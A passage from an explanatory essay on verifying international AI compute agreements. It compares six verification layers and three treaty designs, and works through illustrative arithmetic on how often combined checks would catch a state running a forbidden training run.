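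The time available to detect cheating also shrinks, because both countries keep adding chips during the pause. A follower that started cheating on the first day would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. If it started after two years, it would need only 5.7 months. Inspectors would have to find violations faster, and after 18.9 months the necessary monitoring would cost more than the agreement was worth to the countries. Halving the cost of monitoring would delay that point to 31.8 months. Plan A's pause is supposed to last about five years.

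Gan acknowledges that these dates depend on invented payoffs, so the direction is more reliable than the numbers. An AI agreement needs to set detection times, as the IAEA does, but must shorten them as hardware improves.

### Six layers

Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's job into four parts. It has to confirm that declared models came from the declared work, that they meet the rules, that nothing else ran in known data centres, and that there are no hidden ones. Each of their six layers supplies a different kind of evidence:

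| Layer | What it contributes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The most detailed record of what each chip did | The owner or maker may have compromised the chips |
| Network taps | A record of data passing between chips, from devices that both sides have examined | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other analog sensors | A check that the declared work accounts for all the activity | Researchers have not solved all the technical problems |
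| Whistleblowers | Reports on any kind of violation, with little preparation | A small, loyal team may stay silent |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | Some people lie well |
| Intelligence agencies | Evidence that needs no permission from the other state | Third parties cannot easily check it |

Baker and colleagues think each layer could verify compliance on its own once fully developed. None is fully developed yet, and the layers that rely on people are the hardest to assess for effectiveness.

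### Three designs compared

In a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack and colleagues examine several possible agreements instead of proposing one. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, for example that training will work well across many small sites and that treaties may have to cover secret military uses. One scheme would put simple verification devices in data centres and run sensitive checks in a separate data centre that both sides had examined.

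MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is much more specific. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² FLOP. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site. The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms.

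Plan A would allow more. Once the chips were in jointly audited sites, the United States and China would raise a shared limit on AI capability, then pause in the mid-2030s.

| | Harack and colleagues | Scher and colleagues | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Rules for any work in data centres, including secret work | Training above 10²² FLOP, every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, and some research | An estimated 98.5% of existing chips, and all new ones |
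| Intrusiveness | Lowest by design, since devices report only whether work followed the rules | Inspectors have continuing access to chips and can demand to search suspicious sites | Foreign auditors, network taps and public research |
| Readiness | Not possible today, but possible after five years of serious effort | Inspections could start now, and better chip security would follow | Monitoring technology in one to two years |

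MIRI's limits are the strictest, and DeepSeek-V3 used about three times the training compute they allow. But the exemption for small clusters means a verifier would probably miss many runs that should have had approval, since 16 H100s at 40% utilisation can pass 10²² FLOP in 18 days. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP would take the same cluster about five years, though Rahman's simulation found that a developer could get there sooner by linking several small clusters. Scher and colleagues think their design would be technically sufficient if states adopted it now, but they acknowledge that the political will is missing. They also list its drawbacks, which include lost benefits from AI, leaked secrets and the end of the American lead.

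Plan A's network taps have drawn the strongest privacy objections. The essay on the plan's missing dispute procedure also argues that governments could read almost everything people ask an AI. Only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide would come with a guarantee that nobody stored users' conversations. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* rejects the comparison with a "global panopticon". Tracking chips is much less intrusive than reading what they process, but Plan A's verification does both.

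Estimates of when the monitoring technology will be ready also conflict. Astral Codex Ten, whose author contributed to Plan A, gives one to two years, while Harack and colleagues assume five years of serious effort. The longer estimate seems safer because the pilots are still at an early stage.

### What happens when the checks fail together

No single method is foolproof, so Wasil and colleagues compare a combination to slices of Swiss cheese, in which one slice covers the holes in another. If the checks are independent, the chance that at least one catches a violation is

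1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₆)

Suppose a state carries out a forbidden training run in a declared data centre. The chips' security features have a 50% chance of exposing it, network taps 50%, sensors 40%, whistleblowers 30%, interviews 20% and intelligence agencies 40%. These numbers are invented, and none is impressive. The chance that all six miss is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6 ≈ 0.05

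so together they catch the run about 95% of the time.

But taps and sensors both rely on small trusted clusters to analyse their data. If the state finds a flaw in those clusters that defeats both layers, the total falls to 83%. If the state moves the run to a hidden site, the chips, taps and sensors detect nothing, and inspectors do not know whom to interview. That leaves only whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, and the total falls to 58%. A determined cheater would choose the hidden site, so 58% is a better estimate for this agreement than 95%.

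Adding layers does not protect against a failure that affects all of them. If there is a 10% chance that the state has found a way around all six layers, the chance of detection falls from 95% to about 85%, and adding layers with the same weakness could not raise it above 90%. More layers also mean more false alarms. If each of the six has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one is 26%.

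The same arithmetic helps decide where to spend money. Raising the chips' detection rate from 50% to 90% would increase the combined chance of detection at a declared site from 95% to 99%, but would not change it at a hidden site. Raising the intelligence agencies' rate from 40% to 60% would increase the chance of catching the hidden run from 58% to 72%.
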